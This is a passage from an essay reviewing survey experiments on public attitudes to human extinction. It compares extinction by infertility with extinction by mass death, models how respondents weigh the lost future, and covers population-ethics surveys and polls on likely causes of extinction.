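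The existing results count against the simplest version of each reading. Suggestion can't easily explain why many more people judged extinction uniquely bad in the zebra version, which didn't mention the long term. But that result doesn't establish that people neglect the long term, because someone who had carefully weighed the deaths against the lost future could also change their answer once the deaths mattered less.

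Neglect of the future does not easily explain the results of the version with the reminder. Half of the British participants and 61 percent of the Americans still judged the first difference greater, although they had just read that extinction would leave humanity with no future. Unless they skipped the text, they cannot have overlooked this. They may have given more weight to the people who would die, or they may have expected so little of the future that losing it did not seem very bad.

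Low expectations of the future probably partly explain why people judge the first difference greater. Schubert reports a preliminary study in which people thought that the future would be slightly worse than the present if humanity survived. In the survey of 183 Americans, the average answer was that it would be slightly better. Both answers are far from utopia, so the utopian version asked people to judge a future that few of them expect. Schubert considers this good news because people change their minds about facts more easily than about deep moral convictions, and he argues from past economic growth that the pessimism is unwarranted. But nobody knows whether the far future will be good, so a person who judges the first difference greater because they doubt it has not neglected anything.

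Some people also put the present first after reading the case for the future. DM's *Longtermism summary* describes a small pilot survey by Rethink Priorities in which respondents read one argument that people in need today should come first, and another that influencing the distant future is much more important than anything else. On average, they agreed with the first argument and were near the midpoint of the scale on the second. This supports the critic's view that concern for the living is a real attitude and not an oversight. It also shows that people do not simply agree with whatever argument researchers present, which weakens the charge that the reminder worked by suggestion alone.

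But the pilot did not give the two arguments an equal chance. People who care a great deal about the future can still reject the claim that it matters more than everything else, while the argument for the present included the claim that it is "heartless" to ignore people who need help today. DM suspects that many respondents were unsure what to make of the argument for the future. The survey also found that people who thought nobody can usefully influence the distant future were less willing to support policies aimed at it. Reminding them how long the future might be would not answer their objection.

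The results suggest that most people give the future some weight, but usually less than they give to billions of immediate deaths. The balance seems to depend on what they believe about recovery and the quality of future life. This would explain why the reminder changed some people's judgments but not others', and why the utopian version changed many more. The explanation doesn't require people to have had a fixed opinion before they were asked. Suggestion may still account for part of the effect, but the experiments can't show how much.

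People's behavior outside surveys does not settle the matter either. A critic can point out that political debate is mostly about people now alive and that governments spend little on preventing extinction, but people would behave this way whether they never thought about the distant future or had thought about it and put the present first.

Schubert and colleagues mention five supplementary studies that support their findings, but no independent team appears to have repeated the question about the two differences. Coleman and colleagues, whose 2026 article is the closest follow-up, did not ask it, but they suggest that future research should compare the priority people give to preventing extinction and to other catastrophic risks.

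## Extinction through infertility compared with extinction through mass death

If most people give the lost future some weight, but less than they give to billions of immediate deaths, their answers should change when extinction does far less harm to living people. Asking about universal infertility tests this, because it would also end humanity but without anyone having to die early.

Schubert and colleagues changed the control text for the sterilization condition so that the catastrophe made 80 or 100 percent of people sterile instead of killing them. Schubert said in his talk that people would probably feel less strongly about sterilization than about death, but that humanity would lose the same future if it went extinct. The team therefore predicted that more people would find extinction uniquely bad than in the control condition.

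### Results in Britain and the United States

The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among participants who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | Britain | United States | Both samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infertility | 46.6% (97 of 208) | 28.8% (44 of 153) | 39.1% (141 of 361) |
| Death (control) | 23.5% (50 of 213) | 18.8% (27 of 144) | 21.6% (77 of 357) |
| Difference | 23.2 points | 10.0 points | 17.5 points |

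In Britain the share doubled. In the United States it rose by 10 points, with a P value of 0.059. If the two versions had the same effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 6 times in 100. Researchers usually require a figure below 5 in 100, so Schubert and colleagues report that the American difference was not significant. In their abstract, they nevertheless list less direct harm among the things that make more people find extinction uniquely bad, without mentioning the weaker American result.

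Whether the American result is statistically significant depends on the choice of test. The published P value comes from a chi-squared test with a correction that makes it more cautious, and without the correction the same counts give a P value of 0.043. The sample was also small. With about 150 people in each group, a study would detect a true 10-point rise in the share due to infertility only about half the time. The American counts are consistent with a true rise of anywhere from almost zero to about 20 points.

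Both samples answered the same questions, so it is reasonable to combine their counts. The combined gap is 17.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But the gap may differ between the two countries. The rise was 13 points larger in Britain than in the United States, and it is unclear whether that is more than chance. The difference between the two rises is just significant when measured in percentage points (P = 0.048), but not when measured in odds (P = 0.16). The odds were 2.8 times as high with infertility in Britain and 1.7 times as high in the United States.

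The British and the Americans differed by about 5 points on death, which could easily be due to chance, and by 18 points on infertility, which chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. The other versions of the task also had somewhat smaller effects in the United States. But the American rise was at least three quarters of the British one for the zebras, the reminder and the utopian future, compared with less than half for infertility.

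Nationality may have little to do with this. Schubert said that his team usually recruits Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, while the British participants came from Prolific, so the two samples came from different websites as well as different countries. The researchers also excluded 14 percent of the Americans for not finishing or for failing an attention check, compared with 4 percent of the British. Careless participants who pass such a check anyway answer every version in much the same way, which makes real effects look smaller. That could explain why the effects were generally smaller among Americans, but not why the effect of infertility shrank the most. Women made up 49 percent of the American sample and 35 percent of the British one, so a difference between women's and men's views of infertility could also matter, but the article doesn't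 break down the results by sex.

Excluding people who gave an unexpected ranking does not explain the rise. In Britain, almost the same percentage gave the expected ranking in both versions (82.5 with infertility and 82.9 with death). Among all British participants, 38.5 percent found extinction uniquely bad with infertility and 19.5 percent with death. In the United States, the corresponding figures were 26.3 and 16.5 percent.

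### How less harm can make extinction uniquely bad

A simple model, which is not in the article by Schubert and colleagues, can explain why a gentler catastrophe leads more people to call extinction uniquely bad. Let *h* be the harm done for each percent of the population that the catastrophe strikes, and let *F* be the further loss that occurs only if humanity ends.

The first difference is the harm to 80 percent of people, or 80*h*. The second is the harm to the other 20 percent plus the further loss, or 20*h* + *F*. A person therefore finds extinction uniquely bad if *F* is greater than 60*h*. Less harm per person lowers this threshold, so someone can start to find extinction uniquely bad without caring more about the future.

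Suppose someone sets the further loss at 4,000, the harm of death at 100 per percent of people killed, and the harm of infertility at 30 per percent of people made sterile. These numbers are invented, and only their proportions matter.

| | Death (*h* = 100) | Infertility (*h* = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| First difference (80*h*) | 8,000 | 2,400 |
| Second difference (20*h* + *F*) | 6,000 | 4,600 |
| Further loss needed (60*h*) | 6,000 | 1,800 |
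| Is extinction uniquely bad? | No | Yes |
| Total badness of extinction (100*h* + *F*) | 14,000 | 7,000 |

Among British participants, 47 percent found extinction uniquely bad when it came through infertility, and 23 percent when it came through mass death. "Uniquely bad" describes how extinction compares with a smaller catastrophe of the same kind, so these figures don't show which ending people think is worse. Someone could find extinction uniquely bad only when it comes through infertility, yet consider extinction through mass death twice as bad overall. The researchers never asked which ending is worse, and each participant read about only one of them.

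The model also gives a rough idea of how much people value the future. The researchers randomly assigned people to read about death or infertility, so both groups should have valued the future equally on average. In the death version, about 22 percent judged the further loss worse than killing 60 percent of humanity. In the infertility version, 39 percent judged it worse than sterilizing 60 percent. The other 61 percent apparently considered the loss of the whole future less bad than the infertility of about 4.8 billion people.

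That is a low value to put on the future, and some of these participants may not have been thinking about extinction at all. The control condition's text says that everyone dies, so the end of humanity is hard to miss. The infertility text doesn't mention extinction, so readers have to work out that a world without births will eventually have no people. A participant who thought only about the sadness of childless couples would see four times as much sadness in the first difference as in the second.

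### Harm to the last generation

In the model, people who see no further loss always judge the first difference greater, because for them *F* is zero and 80*h* is more than 20*h* however small *h* becomes. Replacing death with infertility could not change their answer. It seems to follow that the 39 percent of the combined samples who found extinction by infertility uniquely bad all care about something beyond the harm to living people.

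This inference assumes that the harm to the living grows in proportion to the number of people affected, which is a fair assumption about death but a doubtful one about infertility. In his talk, Schubert pointed out that when 80 percent of people can't have children, the other 20 percent still can, so there seems to be much less suffering. He added that he had not thought through all the implications. One is that life would be very different if that 20 percent could not have children either. As long as some people have children, there will be pupils to teach and, later, nurses and farmers. If nobody does, everyone still alive 65 years after the last birth will be at least 65.

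Let *U* stand for this extra harm, which living people suffer only if infertility is universal. The second difference is then 20*h* + *U* + *F*. A person who doesn't care about the empty world afterwards could find extinction by infertility uniquely bad if *U* were greater than 60*h*, or 1,800 in the example. *U* can't affect answers about an immediate catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to grow old. Some participants may therefore have changed their answer because infertility adds a new harm to the living, not because it reduces the original harm.

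In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2024) describes how the harm of ageing could spread. The youngest people would end their lives with hardly any economy and no one to give them medical, material or emotional support. Expecting this, they might be less willing to look after their elders, who might in turn do less for theirs, until everyone alive was worse off. He agrees that this would be part of the reason for alarm, but not all of it.

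Some of this harm would also occur if only 80 percent of people were sterile. Births would fall by at least 80 percent, and if sterility were random, only one couple in 25 would have two fertile partners. Old people would greatly outnumber workers for decades. Ageing therefore also adds to the first difference, and *U* includes only the extra harm of having no young people rather than very few.

Loss of meaning could be a larger part of *U*. Scheffler uses the word "afterlife" for the lives of other people after one's own death. His afterlife conjecture is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become emotionally detached from them. He first considers someone who knows that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after their own death. That prospect would be horrifying partly because the person's children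 and friends would die early. In the infertile world nobody needs to die early, so any remaining horror must have another source.

Scheffler thinks some activities would suffer more than others. Cancer research would lose its goal, a novelist might miss having future readers, and people who keep up a tradition would know it was about to end. He is less certain about pleasures such as food and music, but thinks they might suffer too. He expects relief from severe pain to matter as much as ever and friendship to remain important.

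Unlike a shortage of nurses, this kind of despair would be unlikely to arise unless people already cared about having successors. Scheffler concludes that in some respects the arrival of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. A participant who thinks universal infertility is terrible because everyone would despair is assuming that people care about what comes after them, but the participant need not share that concern. An equivalence theorist can regard the despair as bad and the empty world as neutral.

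Scheffler's critics suggest that the despair might come mainly from shock, because most people in the infertile world grew up expecting humanity to continue. People who had always known that they were the last generation might accept extinction as calmly as we accept our own deaths. Scheffler finds this hard to believe, and expects that such people would lack confidence in their activities from the start. Nobody can observe such a generation, so neither side has much evidence.

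Scheffler's main illustration, the mood of P. D. James's novel, is also open to question. In the novel, suicide increases and the government opens pornography shops to keep people interested in sex. But *If there is no afterlife, does anything matter*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that the main character, Theo, is already numb and indifferent before the infertility begins. He recovers because he falls in love, not because he regains hope for humanity. This weakens the novel as an illustration, but Scheffler's conjecture doesn't depend on it, and he says that James's speculations have no special authority. Theo's recovery suggests that close relationships could protect more people from despair than Scheffler's description of a generally demoralized world allows.

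*Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, describes a planned study that could test part of Scheffler's conjecture. It would examine whether people want humanity to last because knowing that it will gives them a greater sense of personal meaning. If so, Scheffler would be right about an important motive, but we still wouldn't know whether participants in the sterilization condition had this motive in mind when they answered two short questions about a catastrophe.

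Researchers could test more directly whether people are concerned about harm to the last generation by repeating the experiment and telling half of the participants that machines will look after that generation well and that its members will lead long, contented lives. If a much smaller share of this half found extinction uniquely bad, harm to the last generation would explain much of the original result. If the share hardly changed, the participants would probably have been thinking of the lost future.

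Some evidence does not depend on *U*. In the control condition, 77 of 357 people found extinction uniquely bad even though everyone would die at once. They must have seen a loss beyond the deaths themselves, unless they answered carelessly or thought the last deaths matter more than the others. The sterilization condition adds another 17.5 percent, whose reasons are less clear.

### Recovery, a cure and the wrong of imposed sterility

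Replacing death with infertility also improves humanity's prospects after the 80 percent catastrophe. If 80 percent of people became sterile, about 1.6 billion could still have children, and everyone would have decades to adjust while hospitals and power stations continued to work. When discussing the utopian version, Schubert mentions that doubts about recovery may make people less concerned about extinction. Such doubts could also explain some of the effect of infertility.

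Let *r* be the chance that humanity recovers from the 80 percent catastrophe. The first difference is 80*h* + (1 − *r*)*F*, because the catastrophe may itself lead to the loss of the future. The second difference is 20*h* + *rF*. Extinction is uniquely bad only if (2*r* − 1)*F* is greater than 60*h*, which is impossible if *r* is one half or less. So people who think humanity has at most an even chance of recovering should judge the first difference greater, however much they value the future.

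Someone might set the further loss at 20,000, five times as high as in the earlier example, and give humanity a 60 percent chance of recovering after losing 80 percent of its people. Multiplying 20,000 by 0.2 gives 4,000, which is below the threshold of 6,000 for death. If the same person thinks recovery from 80 percent infertility is 95 percent likely, the result is 18,000, far above the threshold of 1,800 for infertility. Most of this change comes from the higher chance of recovery. Even if infertility were as harmful as death, 18,000 would be enough to make extinction uniquely bad.

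People who changed their answers for this reason would care a great deal about the lost future. But their answers would not support the researchers' explanation that infertility makes people focus less on the immediate harm. The article reports no question about how likely participants thought recovery was, or how much suffering they pictured, so readers cannot separate the two effects.

Participants may also have expected someone to find a cure for universal infertility. Scientists would have decades to work on it, and every government would badly want them to succeed. Some participants may have noticed that babies already in the womb were not yet part of "the world's population" and might grow up fertile. A cure that came too late for most people now alive, but in time to save the species, would prevent the further loss but leave most of the harm. In the example with a further loss of 4,000,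 a person who thought such a cure had a 60 percent chance would expect a further loss of only 1,600. This is below the threshold of 1,800, so that person would judge the first difference greater.

Hope of a cure therefore tends to reduce the share of people who find extinction by infertility uniquely bad. It may have kept that share from rising further, but it can't explain the rise. If the Americans were more hopeful about a cure than the British, that would help explain the difference between the samples, but the article reports no data on this.

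Some participants may have seen sterility without consent as a violation of the body and not only as a disappointment for people who want children. This would increase the harm to each person sterilized, and the first difference involves four times as many of these people as the second. If a sense of violation raised *h* from 30 to 70, the threshold would rise from 1,800 to 4,200, and the person in the original example would no longer find extinction uniquely bad. Like hope of a cure, a sense of violation would push judgments away from the result the researchers found. This objection would not arise if everyone chose to remain childless, but the sterilization condition describes a catastrophe that people do not choose.

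### Painless extinction or the death of half of humanity

Schubert and colleagues also asked three questions that compared the loss of the future with a large number of deaths. In scenario A, a catastrophe kills half of the world's population, but humanity returns to its original size and lives on for a very long time. In scenario B, humanity goes extinct painlessly. On scales from 1 (definitely A) to 7 (definitely B), participants said which scenario they would want to prevent, which of two political parties they would support if one worked to prevent A and the other B, and which risk government leaders ought to reduce if they had to choose.

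These questions have two advantages over the sterilization condition. They specify that humanity recovers from the smaller catastrophe, which removes doubts about recovery. They also ask people to choose between two whole outcomes, which is closer than comparing differences to a real decision about what to prevent. If extinction harmed nobody, a person would want to prevent scenario B only if *F* exceeded 50*h*. With the earlier numbers for death, the badness of scenario A is 5,000 and that of scenario B is 4,000, so the person in the example would prevent the deaths.

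But a painless extinction may still harm people. If everyone died in their sleep tonight, nobody would feel anything, but about eight billion lives would be cut short. Someone who cares only about early deaths would then want to prevent scenario B, because it involves twice as many as scenario A. If painless extinction meant that people lived out happy lives and had no children, the same person would want to prevent scenario A. The article doesn't specify how the painless extinction happens, and choosing B is good evidence of concern for the future only if the extinction involves no early deaths.

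The article describes these questions only for the study of 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause, and it doesn't report their answers. It therefore offers no evidence about whether the public would rather prevent a painless extinction or the deaths of four billion people. These 71 people would be a poor guide to public opinion anyway, since most of them already found extinction uniquely bad in the control condition.

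### Asking which ending is worse

No study appears to have asked members of the public to rate both extinction by infertility and extinction by killing. Most people would probably say that killing everyone is worse, since both endings leave the world empty but only killing requires eight billion early deaths. However, someone who expects the despair Scheffler describes to last for most of a century might think a sudden end would be kinder. In the example, universal infertility would be worse if the special harm to the last generation, *U*, were more than 7,000.

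A better experiment would have the same people score how bad it would be if 80 or 100 percent of humanity were either killed or made sterile, using a scale with no upper limit. The scores would show whether each person considers extinction by death or by infertility worse. They would also provide an estimate of the further loss each person sees in extinction, beyond the harm to the people affected. If that harm is proportional to the number of people affected, researchers could estimate the further loss by multiplying a person's score for the 80 percent case by 1.25 and subtracting the result from their score for the matching 100 percent case.

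With the numbers used earlier, the calculation gives 14,000 − 10,000 for death and 7,000 − 3,000 for infertility, or 4,000 in both cases. If someone's scores gave 4,000 for death and 5,500 for infertility, the extra 1,500 would suggest that the person was also counting the misery of the last generation. The researchers would have to state that humanity recovers from both of the smaller catastrophes and that nobody finds a cure for universal infertility, because doubts about either could also make the two estimates differ. Few people would give scores this exact, so averages across large groups would be more informative than any one person's answers.

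## Whether future lives and the survival of the species count in themselves

Mogensen (2023) writes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that the key difference extinction makes is that nobody outlives the people who die. Universal infertility would have this result without early deaths. Apart from the last generation's distress, anything bad about extinction by infertility must therefore be the further loss (*F* in the model above).

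That loss could consist of the happy people who never come into existence, or of the end of humanity as such. A person can care about one and not the other. If humanity shrank to a million people and stayed that size, the species would survive, but most of the people who might have lived would never exist.

### Adding one person to the world

Many philosophers find it intuitive that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. They call this the intuition of neutrality. In Jan Narveson's words, we are "neutral about making happy people". If the public shared this intuition, the absence of future people could not explain why anyone sees a further loss in extinction.

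Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) tested this in two of the nine experiments in *Population ethical intuitions*; the nine had 5,776 American participants in total. Both used a happiness scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) through 0 (neither good nor bad) to +100 (the greatest bliss imaginable). In the first, 157 people imagined a world of one million people at level 0 and rated how much better or worse adding one new person would make it "in terms of its overall value", from 1 (much worse) through 4 (equally good) to 7 (much better). In the second, 369 people rated an addition either to an empty world or to a world of 10 billion people at level 0.

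| World before the addition | New person at +100 | New person at 0 | New person at −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 | 4.25 | 2.38 |
| 1 million people | 5.06 | 4.23 | 3.08 |
| 10 billion people | 4.74 | 4.04 | 3.14 |

On average, participants thought that a happy person made each world better and that an unhappy person made it worse by about the same amount. In the empty world, for example, the happy person's rating was 1.64 points above the midpoint and the unhappy person's was 1.62 below it. The researchers had expected the unhappy person to matter more. Participants in the second experiment could also answer that the question made no sense or that they didn't know, but fewer than 2 percent did.

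Most people may reject the intuition of neutrality, but these averages don't establish that they do. The average rating of 4.74 for the world of 10 billion could arise even if half the participants chose "equally good" and the other half chose 5 or 6.

Participants rated adding a happy person highest when the world was otherwise empty. Benefits to other people cannot explain that rating, because there was nobody else to benefit. Participants may also have counted such benefits in populated worlds, where someone in constant bliss might improve the lives of a million people who feel little. Caviola and colleagues suggest that the rating was higher in the empty world because one person determines the average happiness there but hardly changes the average among 10 billion.

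The new person at level 0 adds no happiness, yet participants favoured adding such a person to the empty world and to the world of one million, though only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Some of them may see a little value in people existing at all, whatever their lives are like.

### A good life as a reason to have a child

Someone can think that a happy person improves the world without thinking that anyone has a reason to create one. The Asymmetry is the view that a bad life is a reason not to create someone, while a good life is no reason to create them. This view makes almost any future look bad on balance. If 99 of every 100 future people were happy and one was miserable, the miserable life would be a reason against having that future, and the happy lives would be no reason for it. Some philosophers have concluded that the Asymmetry favours extinction, though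 others dispute the argument.

Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, asked Americans about a couple who have two children and are undecided about having a third. Participants read a series of facts, such as that the child would be good at sports, and said whether each was an ethical reason for having the child, a reason against, or irrelevant. One fact was that the child would have "an especially good and happy life, well worth living", and another was that the child's life would be especially bad and not worth living. A second study asked only about these two facts and let people rate how strongly each counted.

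| What participants treated as relevant | First study (232 people) | Second study (186 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Both the good life and the bad life | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Only the bad life (the Asymmetry) | 12.5% | 15.1% |
| Only the good life | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| Neither | 8.6% | 7.0% |

About one person in seven gave the answer that the Asymmetry implies. The order of the questions had some effect. In the first study, 80 percent of those who saw the bad life first treated both facts as relevant, compared with 68 percent of those who saw the good life first. This effect appeared mainly among people who did poorly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions. Spears suggests that some people are drawn to the Asymmetry at first and abandon it when they reflect. Another possible explanation is that people who have just said that a bad life matters want to look consistent when asked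 about a good one.

In a third study, each of 426 people saw one rating of the child's quality of life, from 0 to 10. The share who counted that quality of life in favour of having the child rose by about 5 percentage points with each step up the scale. Even for the best possible life, the share was only about 47 percent, according to Aaron (2022) in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*. He took this figure from a graph of the 239 participants who had understood the questionnaire. That is about 22 people per rating, so the true share could easily be 20 points higher or lower.

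The wording of the third study may explain part of the gap between its results and the earlier ones. Its "irrelevant" option added that the fact might still matter to the couple "for reasons unrelated to morality". This gave an obvious answer to people who thought a happy child would be lovely for the family but not a moral matter. If some people with this view called the good life an ethical reason in the earlier studies, the figure of three quarters is too high.

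Aaron's main objection is that people who called the good life a reason may not have meant that it is good to create happy people. They may have been thinking of the joy the child would bring to its parents and siblings, or of a religious duty to have children. Knowing the child would be happy would also relieve an undecided couple of the fear that it might be seriously ill. And some philosophers hold that the good things in a life can make up for the bad things in it, such as a painful illness, without being a reason to create that life. Participants with any of these thoughts would probably have chosen "reason in favour", because the other two options fit their thinking even less well.

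Spears had partly anticipated the point about families. In a further study of 264 people, half read that the parents, their other children and everyone else would be "just as well off" with or without the baby. Both halves gave much the same answers. Aaron replies that the parents in the story might not know this, and that the statement does not address fears for the child itself. In his *Reply to Aaron* (2022), Spears calls the questions appropriate and says that some people have the intuition behind the Asymmetry and some don't, and that researchers can find this out only by studying people.

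The empty-world experiment answers most of Aaron's objections better than the further study does. It involved no undecided couple and no siblings, and a life at +100 has no illness to worry about or make up for. Religious motives could still have influenced the responses. The evidence that people see value in new happy lives is therefore fairly good, but much of it concerns what makes a world better, not what anyone should do. *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry* notes that most people think there is no obligation to create happy people, although it seems plausible that there is some reason to.

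### How good the future would have to be

Infertility prevents miserable lives as well as happy ones, so someone who counts unborn people must also decide how to weigh the two. Caviola and colleagues asked 474 people about a world where everyone is either extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. Some participants said what percentage of people would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. Their average was 76 percent, or about three happy people for every unhappy one. Others said what percentage of each person's time would have to be happy, and their average was 75 percent.

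Participants may simply have thought that the suffering of torture is more intense than the happiness of falling in love. In a second experiment, with 356 people, the required share of happy people was 72 percent when both feelings were extreme and 65 percent when both were mild. In a third, the researchers told 278 people that the mild happiness and mild suffering were equally intense, so that anyone who had an hour of each would call the two hours neutral overall. Participants who judged a population still wanted 62 percent to be happy, on average. But the most common answer was 51 percent, and 37 percent of participants said either 50 or 51, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight.

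These answers conflict with the balanced ratings for adding one person. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people judge a whole population differently from a change to an existing one. Universal infertility would determine whether any future population exists, so it is closer to the question about a whole world.

If so, two people could make the same forecast and disagree about extinction. Suppose both expect 55 percent of future people to be happy and the rest to be equally unhappy. The one who requires 51 percent to be happy would think that infertility prevents something good, while the one who requires 62 percent would think it prevents something bad, at least if only happiness and suffering count. This may be one reason some people call extinction neutral or even good, although no study seems to have asked the same participants both questions.

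### Whether more happy people are always better

The argument that extinction could prevent 500 trillion good lives has full force only for totalists, who judge a population by the sum of its happiness. Averagists judge it by average happiness. An averagist who counts everyone who ever lives would see extinction as a loss only if future people would be happier than those who have lived so far. If they would be equally happy, their existence would not change the average.

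Caviola and colleagues asked 789 people which of two civilizations they preferred. Both would last for millions of years, and they differed only in size. The researchers ruled out overpopulation and shortages by giving both civilizations several Earth-like planets. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

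| Lives in both civilizations | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but slightly preferred one billion to ten billion. Strict averagists would have answered 4 every time, rating the two populations equally good. When asked for the ideal size of a happy civilization, participants gave a median answer of 1.5 million, far below the Earth's present population.

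Most of the decline in ratings as populations grew seems to come from a dislike of very large populations, because ratings for neutral lives fell almost as steeply as ratings for happy ones. Several participants mentioned crowding in their comments despite the extra planets. The decline therefore doesn't show that people see no value in the extra nine billion happy lives. Participants rated happy lives above neutral ones at every size, but the gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.35 and then 0.23. Happiness still counted in favour of more people, though apparently less so when there were already a great many.

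Participants also cared about average happiness. When 427 people compared 4,000 people at +60 with 6,000 at +40, both totaling 240,000, they clearly preferred the smaller, happier group, with a mean answer of 2.35 on a similar scale. Another 398 people compared 4,000 people at −60 with 6,000 at −40 and preferred the larger, less unhappy group. Only 47 percent of these participants recognized that the totals were equal, but the pattern was the same among those who did all the sums correctly.

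In another experiment, 213 people compared 1,000 people at a happiness level of +100 with larger, less happy groups. They preferred 100,000 people at +90 to the 1,000, but they preferred the 1,000 to a billion people at +50, even though the billion had 500,000 times as much total happiness. Anyone who reasons like this will not be much moved by the number of people who could live in the future if those people would be only moderately happy.

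The focus on averages also led to answers that few people would defend. In the last experiment, 482 people compared a civilization of 1,000 with one that had the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 who were less happy or less unhappy than the first. When the original 1,000 were at a happiness level of −100, participants tended to prefer the civilization with another 1,000 at −90, which is close to torture, because the addition raised the average. Yet when asked in general terms, the same participants said that it is bad for such unhappy people to come into existence.

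Half of the participants in these last two experiments were told to think hard, and the other half to follow their gut reaction. Those who thought hard gave somewhat more weight to totals, but even they preferred 1,000 people at +100 to a billion at +50, with an average of 3.55. When they considered adding less happy people to a happy population, their average was 3.91, almost exactly in the middle. Caviola and colleagues go further than these results when they infer that many people, especially after careful reflection, may support a broadly totalist position on which future generations matter far more than they do in today's decisions.

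### Wanting humanity to last

Valuing new happy people correlated only 0.22 with judging extinction bad in the earlier result, which suggests that people also have other reasons for their judgments. They may want humanity to continue, apart from the happiness of the people in it. Coleman and colleagues tested for this by asking participants to compare two futures. In one, 1 million people are alive at any time and humanity lasts for 300,000 years. In the other, 1 billion are alive at any time and it lasts for 300 years. Both contain 300 billion years of human life, or four billion people who each live to 75, and everyone is equally happy. Totalists and averagists should therefore have no preference, but participants preferred the longer future.

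The researchers conclude that people value humanity's continued existence in addition to welfare. Their published summary doesn't give the number of participants or the strength of the preference, so it is hard to say how common this attitude is. They planned a follow-up on personal meaning, but no results seem to have appeared.

The experiments on population size suggest two other explanations. The first is that people prefer small populations. Those who think 1.5 million is the ideal size would choose a world of 1 million over a world of 1 billion even if both lasted equally long.

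The second explanation is that each extra person alive at the same time may add less value than the one before, as the ratings for the empty and full worlds suggest. Suppose the value of a year is the square root of the number of happy people alive in it. A year with 1 million people is then worth 1,000, and 300,000 such years are worth 300 million. A year with 1 billion people is worth about 31,600, and 300 such years are worth about 9.5 million. The longer future is worth more than thirty times as much, even though this formula gives no value to the survival of the species as such. Any other rule that gives less value to each extra person alive at the same time will also favour spreading the same number of lives over a longer period.

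A different version of the question could separate these explanations. Researchers could offer a choice between 1,000 people at a time for 300,000 years and 10,000 people at a time for 30,000 years, which again gives the same total, and specify that everyone's life is exactly neutral. Participants in the study of civilizations preferred 10,000 neutral people to 1,000, so a liking for small populations could not explain a choice of the longer future. Happiness could not explain it either, because neither future would contain any net happiness. People who still chose the longer future would probably do so because they want humanity to last.

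Two other findings hint at such a wish. When Caviola and colleagues asked for the ideal size of an unhappy civilization, the median answer was 100 people, although having no people would have meant no suffering. The researchers suggest that participants may have an intrinsic preference for humanity's continued existence. But because the question asked how large a civilization should be, many participants may have assumed that it had to include someone. In the zebra experiment, people were readier to see a special loss in the end of that species than in the end of their own, though presumably few were thinking about the happiness of future zebras.

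People may also want humanity to last because of what it could achieve, which would fit the strong concern about lost progress found in Coleman and colleagues' surveys. Someone with this motive would prefer humanity to last 300,000 years rather than 300, but might stop caring about its survival if it learned and created nothing.

### What the two attitudes imply for infertility

Valuing future lives and valuing the species often lead to the same judgment about universal infertility, but for different reasons. The table shows what each view implies if the last generation lived contentedly and future people would have been happy.

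| What a person values | Everyone becomes infertile | Births fall until humanity settles at 1 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Neither future lives nor the species | No further loss | No further loss |
| Future happy lives only | A very large loss | Also a very large loss, since most of those lives are missing |
| The survival of the species only | A serious loss | No loss |
| Both | A very large loss | A large loss, but less than extinction |

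The third row describes someone who accepts the intuition of neutrality and still objects to extinction. This person doesn't think the world needs more happy people, but wants human beings to exist. In the earlier numerical example, extinction by infertility was uniquely bad if the further loss exceeded 1,800. Someone who gives future lives no value and the survival of the species a value of 4,000 passes that threshold, and so can someone who values only future lives. The sterilization condition therefore cannot distinguish between them.

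The two attitudes can also conflict. Someone who expects most future lives to be miserable may think infertility would prevent suffering and still be sad to see humanity end. If the two considerations roughly balance, that person might call extinction "neither good nor bad" despite caring a great deal about both.

Researchers could separate the two attitudes by asking people to choose between a humanity of 8 billion that becomes infertile after 1,000 years and a humanity of 1 million that lasts for 300,000 years. The first future has about 27 times as many years of human life. If everyone in both futures were equally happy, a person who only adds up happiness would have to choose the first, and a person who cares only about the survival of the species would choose the second.

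## How the cause of extinction and the element of choice affect judgments

None of the experiments described so far varied who or what causes a catastrophe, or whether people agree to it. People may judge a natural virus that makes everyone infertile very differently from a deliberate attack with the same effect, or from a worldwide decision to stop having children.

### The causes people expect

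Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. Participants typed their own answers, without any suggested causes. After weighting the answers to match the adult population, the researchers estimate that 58 percent of Britons would name climate change, 42 percent nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, 37 percent a pandemic and 9 percent AI. When they combined weapons of mass destruction with war in general, the share was 75 percent.

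They also had a category for "underpopulation", which covered infertility, population collapse and people not having children. They report no percentage for it in their written results and don't discuss it. In April 2023, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 American citizens directly about nine possible causes of extinction, including infertility. The table shows six of these causes.

| Possible cause | At least somewhat likely to end humanity | At least somewhat concerned about it |
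|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 70% | 66% |
| World war | 67% | 66% |
| An act of God | 62% | 42% |
| AI | 44% | 46% |
| A global inability to have children | 36% | 31% |
| An alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

Of the nine causes, only an alien invasion worried fewer people than infertility. Infertility was not an option in YouGov's *The Rapture* (2025), for which Americans chose the most likely causes of extinction from a list that included zombies and the death of all bees.

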